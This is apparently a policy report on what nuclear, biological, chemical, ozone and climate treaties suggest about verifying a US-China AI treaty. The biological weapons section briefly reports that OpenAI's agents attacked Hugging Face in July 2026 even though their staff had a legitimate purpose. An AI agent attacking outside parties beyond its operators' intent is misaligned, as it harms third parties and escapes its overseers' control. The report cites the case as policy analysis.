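The US-Soviet treaties put similar limits on two similar countries. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, is openly unequal. It lets the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France keep nuclear weapons, while all other members promise never to acquire them. In return, those members get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. Almost every country has joined. According to Baker, only four other countries have built nuclear weapons outside the treaty, including North Korea, which did so after leaving it.

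The members without nuclear weapons must accept checks, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The main method resembles a bank audit. Each country declares what nuclear material it has and where, plant operators keep accounts of what comes in and goes out, and inspectors compare the accounts with what they find. The inspectors use seals and cameras to check that nobody has touched stored material since their last visit.

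The International Atomic Energy Agency tries to detect any diversion of nuclear material before it reaches a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Critics say a skilled bomb-maker would need only an eighth to a half of these amounts.

Suppose a store holds 100 cans, each containing 2 kilograms of plutonium. A country that wanted 8 kilograms could empty four cans, but inspectors would discover this by quickly weighing all 100. It could instead take 80 grams from every can, but a precise measurement of almost any can would reveal the loss. Taking 800 grams from each of ten cans would be harder to detect. If a share s of the cans is short and inspectors measure n cans at random, the chance that they miss every short can is roughly (1 − s)ⁿ. With a tenth of the cans short,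 22 measurements give about a 90% chance of catching the theft. The IAEA aims for between 90% and 95% for the most sensitive material.

This method would work well for a register of AI chips. If 1% of the chips at a declared site were missing, checking 230 entries at random would find at least one missing chip nine times out of ten, whether the register listed 10,000 chips or 100,000.

Detection also has to be timely. The IAEA bases the time between inspections, usually one, three or twelve months, on how long it would take to turn the nuclear material into a weapon. A large data centre, by contrast, could complete a training run at the MIRI draft's ceiling within hours, so a monthly visit would be far too late. Inspectors would need equipment that monitored the site continuously, or records that its owners could not alter.

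### What Iraq and North Korea got away with

Baker knows of no state that has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under full safeguards. States that wanted a bomb built secret plants instead. Iraq came close to making nuclear weapons this way while it was under inspection, and did some of the work in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. Other governments learned how far it had got only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991. Libya, Syria and Iran also built secret facilities that the IAEA missed.

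The original agreements let inspectors check only declared plants, because the negotiators assumed that intelligence agencies would find any others and that few countries could build a complete secret supply chain. They also thought governments would never let inspectors roam freely. Many governments changed their minds after Iraq's secret program was discovered. A new agreement, the Additional Protocol, requires countries to report more of their nuclear activities, such as the manufacture of centrifuges. It also lets inspectors visit almost any location at 24 hours' notice and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium.

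The protocol has had no known major failure, though few countries have tested it. Most NPT members have adopted it, but each had to agree separately and many have not. The IAEA still depends on intelligence agencies to tell it where to look. An AI inspectorate would probably depend on American and Chinese intelligence, and each country would suspect tips from the other.

IAEA inspectors first visited North Korea in 1992 and found that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. A decade of threats and deals failed to resolve the problem. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA can do little more than report a country to the UN Security Council, whose members have to agree on a response. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried to avoid the need for agreement by including a mechanism that could restore sanctions automatically.

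When North Korea left the treaty, it also kept what it had learned and built as a member. That makes the MIRI draft's rule that a country must give up its chips before leaving seem less eccentric, although nobody could easily enforce it against the United States or China.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Baker, who did most of his research as a contractor for OpenAI, is cautiously optimistic. He considers rules on training models with very large numbers of specialised chips, with inspectors checking compliance through mechanisms built into the chips. He asks whether the objections governments raised in nuclear talks would be any more serious for AI. On secrecy, he points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. He roughly estimates that inspecting AI data centres would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards or less (the IAEA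 spent about $150 million on verification in 2022). Governments also once found unannounced visits to nuclear plants as unthinkable as letting foreign inspectors into a data centre may seem now.

He concludes that the main difficulties would be ones that governments have already overcome, provided that engineers develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing what runs on them and governments begin with a limited system that they can expand.

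The first condition is a large one. The argument also has a gap, because Baker's precedents come from different treaties. The two superpowers let each other inspect military bases, but those bases were not businesses. The IAEA did inspect commercial nuclear plants, but mainly in countries that had given up nuclear weapons, and its inspectors did not work for a rival. No nuclear treaty has required inspections of private companies on behalf of a rival government in the middle of a commercial race, as a US-China treaty with strict limits would.

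The essay in War on the Rocks is more sceptical about arms control for AI. It argues that AI has too many civilian and military uses, that cheating would be hard to detect, and that countries would not want to reveal what their systems can do. Great powers are also reluctant to give up a technology when they don't yet know how much military advantage it will bring. The essay recommends confidence-building measures instead, but says these are easy to abandon. In 2023, for example, Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that a European agreement called for.

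The sceptics have a point that AI chips are harder to count than nuclear material. Uranium and plutonium are rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. AI chips are hard to make, and nearly all of the leading ones come from one company's factories, but they give off nothing distinctive and are easy to ship. Under a treaty, China would help find chips, which it does not do under export controls, but smuggling means many would already be missing when the treaty began.

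AI also has no equivalent of the test flight. Anyone who develops a new long-range missile eventually has to fly it, and the other side can watch, but a company can train and test a model inside a building without changing how the building looks from above.

Civilian use is a problem for nuclear safeguards too, but a smaller one. Power stations do not need uranium enriched to the level that is best for bombs, so inspectors can use the enrichment level to tell when a plant has gone too far. AI chips have no comparable measure. Private ownership seems more manageable, because the NPT makes each government responsible for its plant operators' accounts, and a 1998 IAEA review found no substantiated case of the agency leaking a company's or country's secrets since 1970. Companies may still resist. Baker notes that major uranium producers opposed safeguards on mining, much as one would expect Nvidia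 to oppose chip tracking.

The speed of change is probably the worst mismatch between nuclear weapons and AI. The United States first deployed its current land-based missiles in 1970, and New START could keep the same three limits for 15 years. A fixed training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow more capable models every year as developers found better ways to train them. SALT I had this problem on a smaller scale, when missiles with several warheads made its freeze on launchers much less useful within a few years. The IAEA also fell behind, and needed a near-disaster and a new agreement with each country to catch up. An AI treaty would have to let a technical body change the thresholds without a new ratification, so each country would be accepting limits it had not yet seen.

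Governments still disagree about whether AI could cause a disaster comparable to what an atomic bomb could do, which nobody doubted in 1946. This disagreement makes it harder to justify burdensome limits on AI. But the Baruch Plan failed even though the danger was certain. The US-Soviet hotline and the Partial Test Ban Treaty came only after the Cuban Missile Crisis, which showed leaders how easily they themselves could start a war. OpenAI's July incident was much too small to have a similar effect on leaders.

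### Lessons for equals, and lessons from an unequal treaty

The US-Soviet experience is the better guide for the United States and China, because neither superpower could force the other to accept terms. They started with measures that needed no access, then limited weapons that each could observe on its own, and let inspectors in later, for medium-range missiles before long-range ones. They gave up the same things at the same time. Washington and Beijing could take a similar approach to AI, for instance by first exchanging lists of their largest data centres, which satellites can partly check, and postponing limits on training until they have a trusted way to look inside the centres. But AI may change too fast for such a gradual approach. The INF Treaty came 15 years after SALT I, and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections only under a new leader who wanted to end the arms race.

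The IAEA is a less suitable model for an AI treaty than its popularity implies. OpenAI, for example, compared the international inspectorate it proposed in 2023 to the IAEA. But the agency can inspect widely because most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and the strongest powers wanted to hold them to it. Those powers are not under the same obligation. They offered to let the IAEA into some of their civilian plants, mostly to reassure other countries that safeguards would not put them at a commercial disadvantage. Neither the United States nor China is likely to join an AI treaty as a country that has renounced the technology. The agency's techniques, particularly its accounting, sampling and seals, could still be useful to both.

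If the United States and China instead took the position that the NPT gives the five nuclear powers, they could agree quite easily to keep everyone else away from the most dangerous AI. The MIRI draft is partly unequal in this way, since other members would have much less say than these two countries. But the draft also binds the two countries themselves, and the NPT is least useful as a precedent for that. A treaty that copied only the NPT's inequality would leave most of the world's AI compute, and nearly all frontier models, without limits.

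## What do the bans on biological and chemical weapons show?

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 put the same duties on every member, including the United States and China. They also cover materials and equipment that private companies use to make medicines, plastics and pesticides. In both respects they are closer to an AI treaty than the Non-Proliferation Treaty is. Only the chemical convention has inspectors, so comparing the two gives some idea of how much inspectors help.

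### A ban that depends on purpose

Members of the biological convention promise never to make, store or obtain germs and toxins in types or amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", as quoted on the UN disarmament office's web page *Biological Weapons Convention*. Specialists call this rule the general-purpose criterion. The convention has no list of forbidden germs. A company may grow the bacterium that produces botulinum toxin and sell minute doses as Botox, but a government that puts the same toxin in a bomb breaks the treaty.

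The rule covers even pathogens that nobody has discovered yet (CBW Events, *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026), so, unlike a fixed limit on training compute, it does not go out of date.

Inspectors who found a flask of anthrax bacteria would still have to work out what the owner wanted it for, because vaccine research can start with the same flask. INSS's *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* (2025) adds that weapons bans can fall short when the "weapon" is a workflow of data, design tools and DNA synthesis rather than a single object.

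A treaty could handle AI misuse the same way, for example by banning models developed to attack hospitals, whatever their size or design. Banning models by purpose would not help much against loss of control. OpenAI's staff had a defensible purpose in July 2026, but their agents still attacked Hugging Face. A treaty also needs rules about quantities or methods to address dangers that nobody intends.

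### Why the 1972 convention has no inspectors

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would stop developing biological weapons for attack and would destroy its stocks. According to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, he was under growing pressure over the use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam. His advisers had also concluded that germs were a poor weapon, because they act slowly, the wind can blow them back, and poorer countries could copy them cheaply. The United States was therefore giving up weapons it no longer wanted. If the Soviet Union cheated, American nuclear weapons would still deter an attack.

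In 1968, Britain suggested that negotiators deal with biological weapons separately, because arguments about how to verify a chemical weapons ban were delaying both. The Soviet Union would not accept international inspection, and American officials doubted that inspectors could find a secret biological weapons programme anyway. Under the final treaty, a member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

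Leaving out inspections saved a lot of time. The convention opened for signature in April 1972, less than two and a half years after Nixon's announcement, and entered into force in March 1975.

### Biopreparat and the anthrax at Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union helped to write the convention and then broke it on a large scale. Within about two years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories. Biopreparat did make vaccines and medicines, which gave it a civilian reason to have fermenters and microbiologists, but it also developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. Biopreparat and the Defence Ministry's own laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people.

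In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, killing at least 66 people. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* describes clogged filters and neglected maintenance, and notes that the laboratory did not tell city officials about the accident. The authorities blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate.

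A Russian magazine reported an explosion at the site that November. American analysts then went back over satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, they found evidence of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19 and of a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister. The United States had held this evidence for months without knowing to look for it.

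This evidence suggested an accident but didn't show what the laboratory was making, and the convention allows research on defences against anthrax. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that some allies and independent experts called the evidence thin when Washington made its accusation in 1980. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, found the meat story plausible but later led the study that disproved it, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994). His team mapped where the victims had lived and worked, and found that most had been in a narrow strip running south from the military site. Livestock had died farther south along the same line, which matched the wind direction.

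By then insiders had revealed much of the rest. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, admitted in 1992 that military researchers trying to make a germ weapon had caused the outbreak. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's former deputy director, left for the United States the same year.

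The United States and Britain were so sure that Russia's biological weapons programme was continuing that they challenged Moscow about it as late as 1993, according to *Nuclear blindness*, a 1999 overview. Western experts never got into some of the Defence Ministry's laboratories. Russia has still not properly declared that the programme ended, according to an opinion piece by New Paradigms Forum, and under Vladimir Putin it has gone back to denying that the programme existed.

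Alibekov later said he had believed the Americans were making such weapons too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation and saw no sign of a programme. Inspections might therefore have both exposed the Soviet programme and shown some of the people running it that the Americans had none. American and Chinese AI developers could likewise wrongly believe that the other country has secret projects.

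### The protocol that Washington rejected

After the Soviet revelations, members tried to add inspections to the convention. Negotiations on a protocol began in 1995, and by 2001 the chairman had a draft of about 200 pages. Under the draft, governments would have declared their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain factories. Inspectors would have visited a random selection of declared sites and investigated suspected violations anywhere.

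The United States rejected the draft in July 2001 for three main reasons. It thought inspections would rarely catch violators, who could use undeclared buildings or clean up before inspectors arrived. It feared that visits would expose American drug companies' commercial secrets, such as valuable strains and production methods. And it worried that inspectors would learn which germs American defences could not stop.

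The US government thus objected that inspections would reveal too little about countries that cheated and too much about those that complied. Coe and Vaynman describe this problem, which is severe in biology because a weapons laboratory differs so little from an ordinary one. The Georgetown Security Studies Review gives similar reasons for governments' reluctance today.

The concern about biodefence was real, but not entirely innocent. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the United States had secretly built a small plant that could have produced germs and a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, to study the threat. Officials called this work defensive, but some arms control experts thought it came very close to breaking the convention. Inspectors would have had to judge whether the bomblet was meant for defence.

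Many American allies thought weak inspections were better than none. But the United States objected to the draft, and China, Iran and others disliked what it said about export controls. In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the negotiations, and verification stayed off the agenda for two decades.

### Geneva, and the offer of an AI inspector

In 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with verification again among its topics. The group works by consensus, so any one of the convention's 189 parties (UNODA's count) can block its report. According to CBW Events, there was a clear consensus in February 2026 that a conference in 2027 should create a further group on compliance and verification. The United States wanted that group to consider only the articles that ban the weapons and require their destruction, but many other delegations wanted a wider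 scope.

In August the United States also questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the passage on verification, as CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records. Russia and Iran had raised their own objections in recent sessions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a long dispute over export controls between countries that want easier access to biological technology and those that want to keep the right to refuse sales. The dispute is much like China's complaint about American chip controls.

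By the end of the August session, delegations had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the draft. But no part is final until they agree on all of it, and an Italian ambassador warned that the process could implode. The last session is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026. Even full agreement there would lead only to more talks about verification and would not provide any inspectors.

President Trump had seemed to offer a faster route on 23 September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Carnegie Endowment saw this as a meaningful shift in what the United States was willing to say, and Russia called the idea "brilliant".

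The White House published no plan afterward, and the United States submitted no working paper to the December 2025 session, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026). Instead, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno spoke at a lunchtime event in Geneva that UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025) had advertised as a discussion of AI and verification. He suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual declarations, flag worrying research and screen orders for DNA. He mentioned verification only at the end, without connecting it to AI. No detailed American proposal appears to have come out since.

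The Georgetown review suggests that AI could compare governments' declarations with large amounts of public and commercial data, in many languages, without anyone entering a laboratory. The comparison might reveal a laboratory that buys far more equipment than its declared work needs, but it could not show what the laboratory was for. Other countries would also have to trust whoever built the system.

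The deadlock in Geneva is only partly relevant to an AI treaty, because the United States and China do not need the consent of 187 other countries to make a deal. But American doubts about binding verification would matter just as much in talks with Beijing alone. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, goes further and calls proposals for an agreement against AI-made biological weapons "disconnected from reality".

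### Inspectors in chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention also defines its ban by purpose, but it adds lists of chemicals and amounts that inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can measure. The convention entered into force in 1997. It has 193 member states, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (2026).

| Category | Example | Ordinary use | Main rule |
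|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | Almost none | At most one tonne per country, for research, medicine or protection |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used to make mustard gas | Inks and dyes | Plants declare it above 1 tonne a year and face inspection above 10 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Plastics | Plants declare it above 30 tonnes a year and face inspection above 200 |
| Most other organic chemicals | Methanol | Fuels and solvents | Plants declare production above 200 tonnes a year and may face inspection |

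Most of the chemical rules don't apply to small producers, because checking every laboratory would be very expensive and a few kilograms of an industrial chemical are of little use to an army. The size limits in the MIRI draft work similarly.

OPCW inspectors visit more than 200 civilian sites in a typical year. They compare a plant's records and equipment with what its government has declared, and look for signs of banned chemicals. A member that suspects a violation can also demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. The accused country has no right to refuse. Only a three-quarters vote of the organisation's executive council, held within 12 hours, can stop the inspection. These rules are much stricter than the MIRI draft, which appears to give each of the two powers a veto.

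The United States had proposed inspections of this kind in 1984, when few people expected the Soviet Union to agree. It did in 1987, and American officials began to worry about their own secrets. The solution was "managed access", which British officials helped develop through practice inspections at military sites. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit chemical tests to checking whether a banned substance is present, and it can let inspectors pick rooms at random instead of seeing them all. But it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it hides is unrelated to chemical weapons.

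Chemical companies helped to design this system. Their trade associations met the negotiators regularly from the late 1980s and opened plants for trial inspections. The companies wanted to distance themselves from poison gas and preferred rules they had helped to write. The convention also restricts trade with countries outside it, so American companies stood to lose exports if the United States stayed out. They lobbied the Senate to ratify the convention, whereas the American drug industry opposed the biological protocol. An AI treaty that let members buy chips more freely could win over some companies in the same way.

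Eight countries declared stockpiles under the Chemical Weapons Convention, totaling about 72,000 tonnes, nearly all of it Russian or American. Inspectors watched the destruction, which Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, 11 years after the final deadline. No other treaty has verifiably eliminated such a large class of declared weapons.

The limits of this success became clear within months of Russia's last destruction ceremony. In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent, a type that the Soviet Union developed and Russia had never declared. Britain blamed the Russian state. In July 2025 it also condemned Russia's use of chemical weapons in Ukraine, according to a digest from IDSA (2025), an Indian defence institute. Russia denies both accusations.

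No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection, in these disputes or at any other time. A government whose request turns up nothing looks foolish and may have revealed what its spies know, and the accused can demand an inspection in return. The host can keep inspectors outside the suspected site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country, although they may watch the exits. The operators of a data centre could hardly remove 80,000 chips in that time, but they could delete a model in minutes. The United States has weakened the system further with a 1998 law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

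### Syria

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the government's forces. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and foreign ships had carried all of it out of the country by June 2014, during a civil war.

But OPCW specialists kept finding gaps in the declaration, and the government changed it many times. In April 2017 government aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun and killed more than 80 people, according to a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW. Russia, Syria's ally, then used its Security Council veto to end that investigation. OPCW members voted in 2018 to let the organisation identify attackers itself, over Russian and Chinese objections, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights.

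None of this made Bashar al-Assad's government fully disclose its chemical weapons programme. The OPCW gained much better access only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024, and it says it may have to examine more than 100 sites in Syria.

In Syria, inspectors removed nearly all the chemical weapons the government admitted to having and collected good evidence that it was hiding more. But they could not force it to tell the truth, and Russia could veto UN Security Council action against it. Under an AI treaty, inspectors would be equally unable to force the United States or China to tell the truth, and neither country would need a protector, because nobody could credibly threaten to bomb it into compliance.

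### Where AI fits

AI shares many of the features of biology that made the protocol so hard to agree on. The same work can cure or harm, and much of it happens in private companies with valuable secrets. Stolen model weights can be copied as easily as stolen bacteria can be grown. Running or modifying an existing model also takes far less hardware than training a new one. A ban on using small models to design pathogens would therefore closely resemble the Biological Weapons Convention, because the rule would be clear but compliance would be very hard to check.

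Training a frontier model is more like chemical production. It takes tens of thousands of chips and as much electricity as a town uses, so a treaty could set thresholds and require inspections of sites above them. The OPCW monitors several thousand industrial plants, while far fewer data centres could train a leading model. Managed access offers a starting point for protecting secrets inside those data centres.

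The main obstacle to a treaty is that both governments expect AI to be extremely valuable, and neither precedent removes it. The great powers gave up biological and chemical weapons partly because their generals had little use for them. Biological weapons were unreliable, so they might not have spread much even without the Biological Weapons Convention, though CBW Events credits the convention with a major part in preventing their wide spread and may be right.

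The Soviet case shows that governments can quickly agree to a ban without checks, and that one of them can break it in secret for many years. Such a ban would be riskier for AI than it was for biological weapons in 1972. Nixon could tolerate Soviet cheating because biological weapons were unlikely to change the balance of power, but a secret lead in AI might change it. Biopreparat is still poor evidence that every ban on a dual-use technology must fail, because no inspector had the right to look for it. The chemical convention did give inspectors the right to look for violations, and under it governments destroyed vast stockpiles and most members seem to have complied.

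AI may not remain as open to inspection as chemical weapons are. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer chips to reach a given level of ability, so work that needs a large data centre today may fit in an ordinary office building by the 2040s. Inspections of large sites would still detect attempts to build the most powerful models, but they would become less effective at detecting work on models only as capable as the best ones of a few years earlier.

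## What do the ozone and climate agreements show?

The ozone and climate agreements limit things that people pay for every day, such as refrigeration and electricity, so they show better than the weapons bans whether countries will give up something profitable. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has nearly eliminated the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The climate agreements have achieved much less, and the United States has left the latest one twice.

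### How the Montreal Protocol worked

Manufacturers used gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. CFCs release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later, before anyone had proved that CFCs caused the hole. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a paper on global AI governance, cites the protocol as a case of swift international action.

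The Montreal Protocol at first required industrial countries only to halve their production and use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. But members can tighten the schedule for a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote, and the new schedule binds everyone without another round of ratification. By 1998 they had adjusted or amended the treaty seven times (Barrett 2008, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*). Production of CFCs for most uses officially ended worldwide in 2010. The United States and China would be much more reluctant to let other countries outvote them on AI thresholds than on refrigerants.

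Barrett thinks the treaty's design made a large difference. The treaty limits each country's consumption as well as its production, so a country can't close its factories and import CFCs instead. Poorer countries had to reach the same end point as rich ones, but later, and since 1990 a fund has paid their costs. Rich countries had put $2.27 billion into it by 2007. China joined the treaty in 1991, after the fund was created. The treaty also bans members from trading CFCs, or products that contain them, with countries outside it. Members have never had to use this ban, because the threat was enough to bring the other countries in.

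Industry had less to lose than it first feared. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they were also best placed to make the substitutes, so the treaty created a new market for them as it phased out CFCs.

Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, and the world has phased out about 98% of ozone-depleting substances. The amount of ozone-depleting chlorine in the atmosphere fell by about 15% between 1994 and 2021, according to *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) from NOAA, the American government agency that monitors the atmosphere. If the decline continues, the ozone layer should recover by the middle or later part of this century.

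The circumstances of the ozone treaty were unusually favourable, however. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) argues that the benefits of a ban were so large compared with its cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. The treaty mainly had to win over poorer countries and stop production from moving to countries outside it. Neither the United States nor China currently sees AI limits as worth adopting alone. The makers of frontier models also have no obvious substitute to sell, although they could still earn a good deal from narrower systems that a treaty allowed.

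### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

Each member of the Montreal Protocol reports its own production. According to those reports, CFC production for the banned uses had stopped by 2010, so the concentration of CFC-11, a gas used in foam, should have begun to fall faster. By 2013 it was falling more slowly. Two networks with a total of 13 remote measuring sites detected the slowdown, and in 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA announced that the likely reason was an increase in emissions. NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* puts the increase at more than 13,000 tonnes a year, which raised emissions about 25% above the earlier average.

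Scientists then found that at least 40 to 60% of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions came from eastern China. Two stations in eastern Asia had detected plumes of polluted air, and researchers used wind data to trace them to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Old refrigerators and foam also leak CFC-11, but the region's emissions of its raw material and of a chemical that usually forms alongside it had risen and fallen in a similar pattern, which pointed to new production.

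Chinese officials told treaty meetings in 2018 and 2019 that factory inspections had found only very small amounts of CFC-11 compared with what the measurements implied. They also reported arrests, seizures and the demolition of production facilities, according to the German science news service idw. Global CFC-11 emissions fell by 26% between 2018 and 2019, returning to roughly their earlier level. Nobody could identify the regions behind the rest of the increase because the measuring network had gaps. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* reports that carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, was still escaping there. This is weaker evidence of cheating because the treaty allows the chemical to be used in making other chemicals.

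This case is encouraging because outsiders detected a violation on Chinese territory without entering China, and the Chinese government then acted against its own companies. But the government had little reason to protect a few makers of cheap foam, and would have much more reason to protect a leading AI developer. Foreign scientists also couldn't detect a training run by sampling the air, because it releases no distinctive gas.

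The violation lasted about five years before anyone announced it. The delay did limited damage, since NOAA estimates that the violation will add less than 2.5% to the chlorine in the atmosphere, but five years of secret AI development could be enough to decide the AI race.

### Kyoto's binding targets

The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (1992) set a general aim of avoiding dangerous climate change but did not require specific emissions cuts. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added binding targets for industrial countries to cut their emissions by about 5% on average between 2008 and 2012. China, India and other developing countries had no targets. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. Before the protocol was agreed, the Senate had voted 95–0 against any deal that left developing countries without targets.

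Other countries took part largely because Kyoto required little of them. Russia, for example, only had to keep its emissions at their 1990 level, and they had already fallen by more than a quarter with the collapse of Soviet industry. Canada did have to cut its emissions, by 6%, but Barrett notes that by 2005 they were 30% above the target. The penalty for missing a target was a further cut in the next period, equal to the excess plus 30%. But a country had to agree to its own next target, so it could cancel the penalty by insisting on a generous one. Canada instead withdrew from the protocol, giving notice in December 2011 and leaving a year later, about two weeks before the first period ended.

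Barrett concludes that a climate treaty must simultaneously attract members, make them comply and require large emissions cuts. Strengthening one of these tends to weaken another. For example, after the United States refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, Canada and Japan obtained easier accounting rules in return for joining. An AI treaty could fail in the same way if negotiators kept raising the compute threshold until both governments were willing to sign.

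### Paris and the American exits

A deal between the United States and China prepared the next agreement. In Beijing on 12 November 2014, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their climate targets together. The United States would cut its emissions by 26–28% from their 2005 level by 2025, and China's carbon dioxide emissions would stop rising by around 2030. The commitment was political rather than legally binding, but it ended each country's use of the other as a reason to do nothing. It also made it harder for smaller emitters to refuse targets of their own.

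Countries adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015. Its procedures are binding. Each member must submit a plan with a target, replace it every five years and report on its progress. But members choose their own targets, and a country that misses its target doesn't break international law. In the last hours of the talks, American lawyers found that the draft said rich countries "shall" take on economy-wide targets, and had it changed to "should".

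| | Montreal, 1987 | Kyoto, 1997 | Paris, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must make cuts | All countries, poorer ones later | Industrial countries | Each country sets its own target |
| Are the targets binding? | Yes | Yes | No, but plans and reports are |
| Cost of staying out | No trade with members in the listed chemicals | None | None |
| United States | Member | Signed, never ratified | Joined 2016, left 2020, rejoined 2021, left 2026 |
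| China | Member since 1991 | Member without a target | Member since 2016 |

The second American withdrawal from Paris took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. President Trump also announced that month that the United States would leave the 1992 convention. E&E News' *Clock starts ticking for US withdrawal from climate treaty* reports that this exit takes effect on 27 February 2027, so in early December 2026 the United States is still formally a member. Both withdrawals follow the treaties' rules, which require a year's notice.

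Under an AI treaty modelled on the Paris Agreement, the United States and China would each publish limits for their own developers, update them regularly and report on compliance. The treaty would be binding, and probably one of the easier ones to conclude, but neither country would have a legal duty to keep to its limits.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends an even shorter notice period of four months for an AI treaty. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long, and members would want to be free to respond if a country outside the treaty started to catch up. The drawback is that a new American president could withdraw the United States within months of taking office.

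### Why only three countries cooperate

Barrett uses a simple model of self-enforcing agreements to explain why so many countries prefer to let others make the effort. An agreement is self-enforcing if each member prefers to keep it without an outside power compelling it to. Suppose cutting emissions costs a country 1 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 0.4. If k countries join a treaty and all of them cut, each member gets 0.4k − 1 and each outsider gets 0.4k.

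| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

One or two countries would lose by cutting, so a group gains only once it has three members. If one of the three leaves, the other two stop cutting and the country that left gets 0 instead of 0.2, so it is better off staying. A fourth country gets 1.2 for doing nothing and would get only 0.6 by joining, so it stays out. The stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit. Here that ratio is 1/0.4, or 2.5, so the stable number is three.

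In the model, only three countries make cuts, however many countries exist. In a world of 190 countries, each would gain 75 units if they all made cuts. When only three do, those three gain 0.2 each and the others gain 1.2 each, so the combined gain is less than 2% of the possible total.

Larger groups are stable only when there is less to gain. If each country's cut gave every country a benefit of 0.01 instead of 0.4, a stable treaty would have 101 members. But even if all 190 countries made cuts, each would have a net gain of only 0.9. These numbers depend on the assumptions. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) cites a result that at most four countries join under another common set of cost and benefit curves.

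One objection is that countries meet repeatedly, so all 190 could agree to stop cutting emissions for good if any one of them cheated. This threat would deter cheating if countries believed it, but Barrett replies that they wouldn't. If one country dropped out, the other 189 would each still get 74.6 by carrying on, and they would quickly agree to do so. In some later models, large agreements are stable, for example when a defection would delay any new agreement for a long time.

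### What a threat to trade changes

Now suppose that members refuse to trade with outsiders, which costs each outsider 0.02 per member. Joining costs a country a net 0.6, because it pays 1 for its own cut and gets 0.4 of the benefit. With 20 members, the boycott costs an outsider only 0.4, so it stays out. With 40 members, the boycott costs it 0.8, so it joins, which makes staying out even worse for the rest. Once there are more than 30 members, every outsider wants to join, and eventually all of them do.

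The difficulty is getting past 30. *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* (Barrett, 1997) finds that a credible threat of trade sanctions may produce full cooperation if the treaty also has a minimum participation clause, so that nobody has to act until enough countries have joined. The Montreal Protocol had such a clause, which required ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption.

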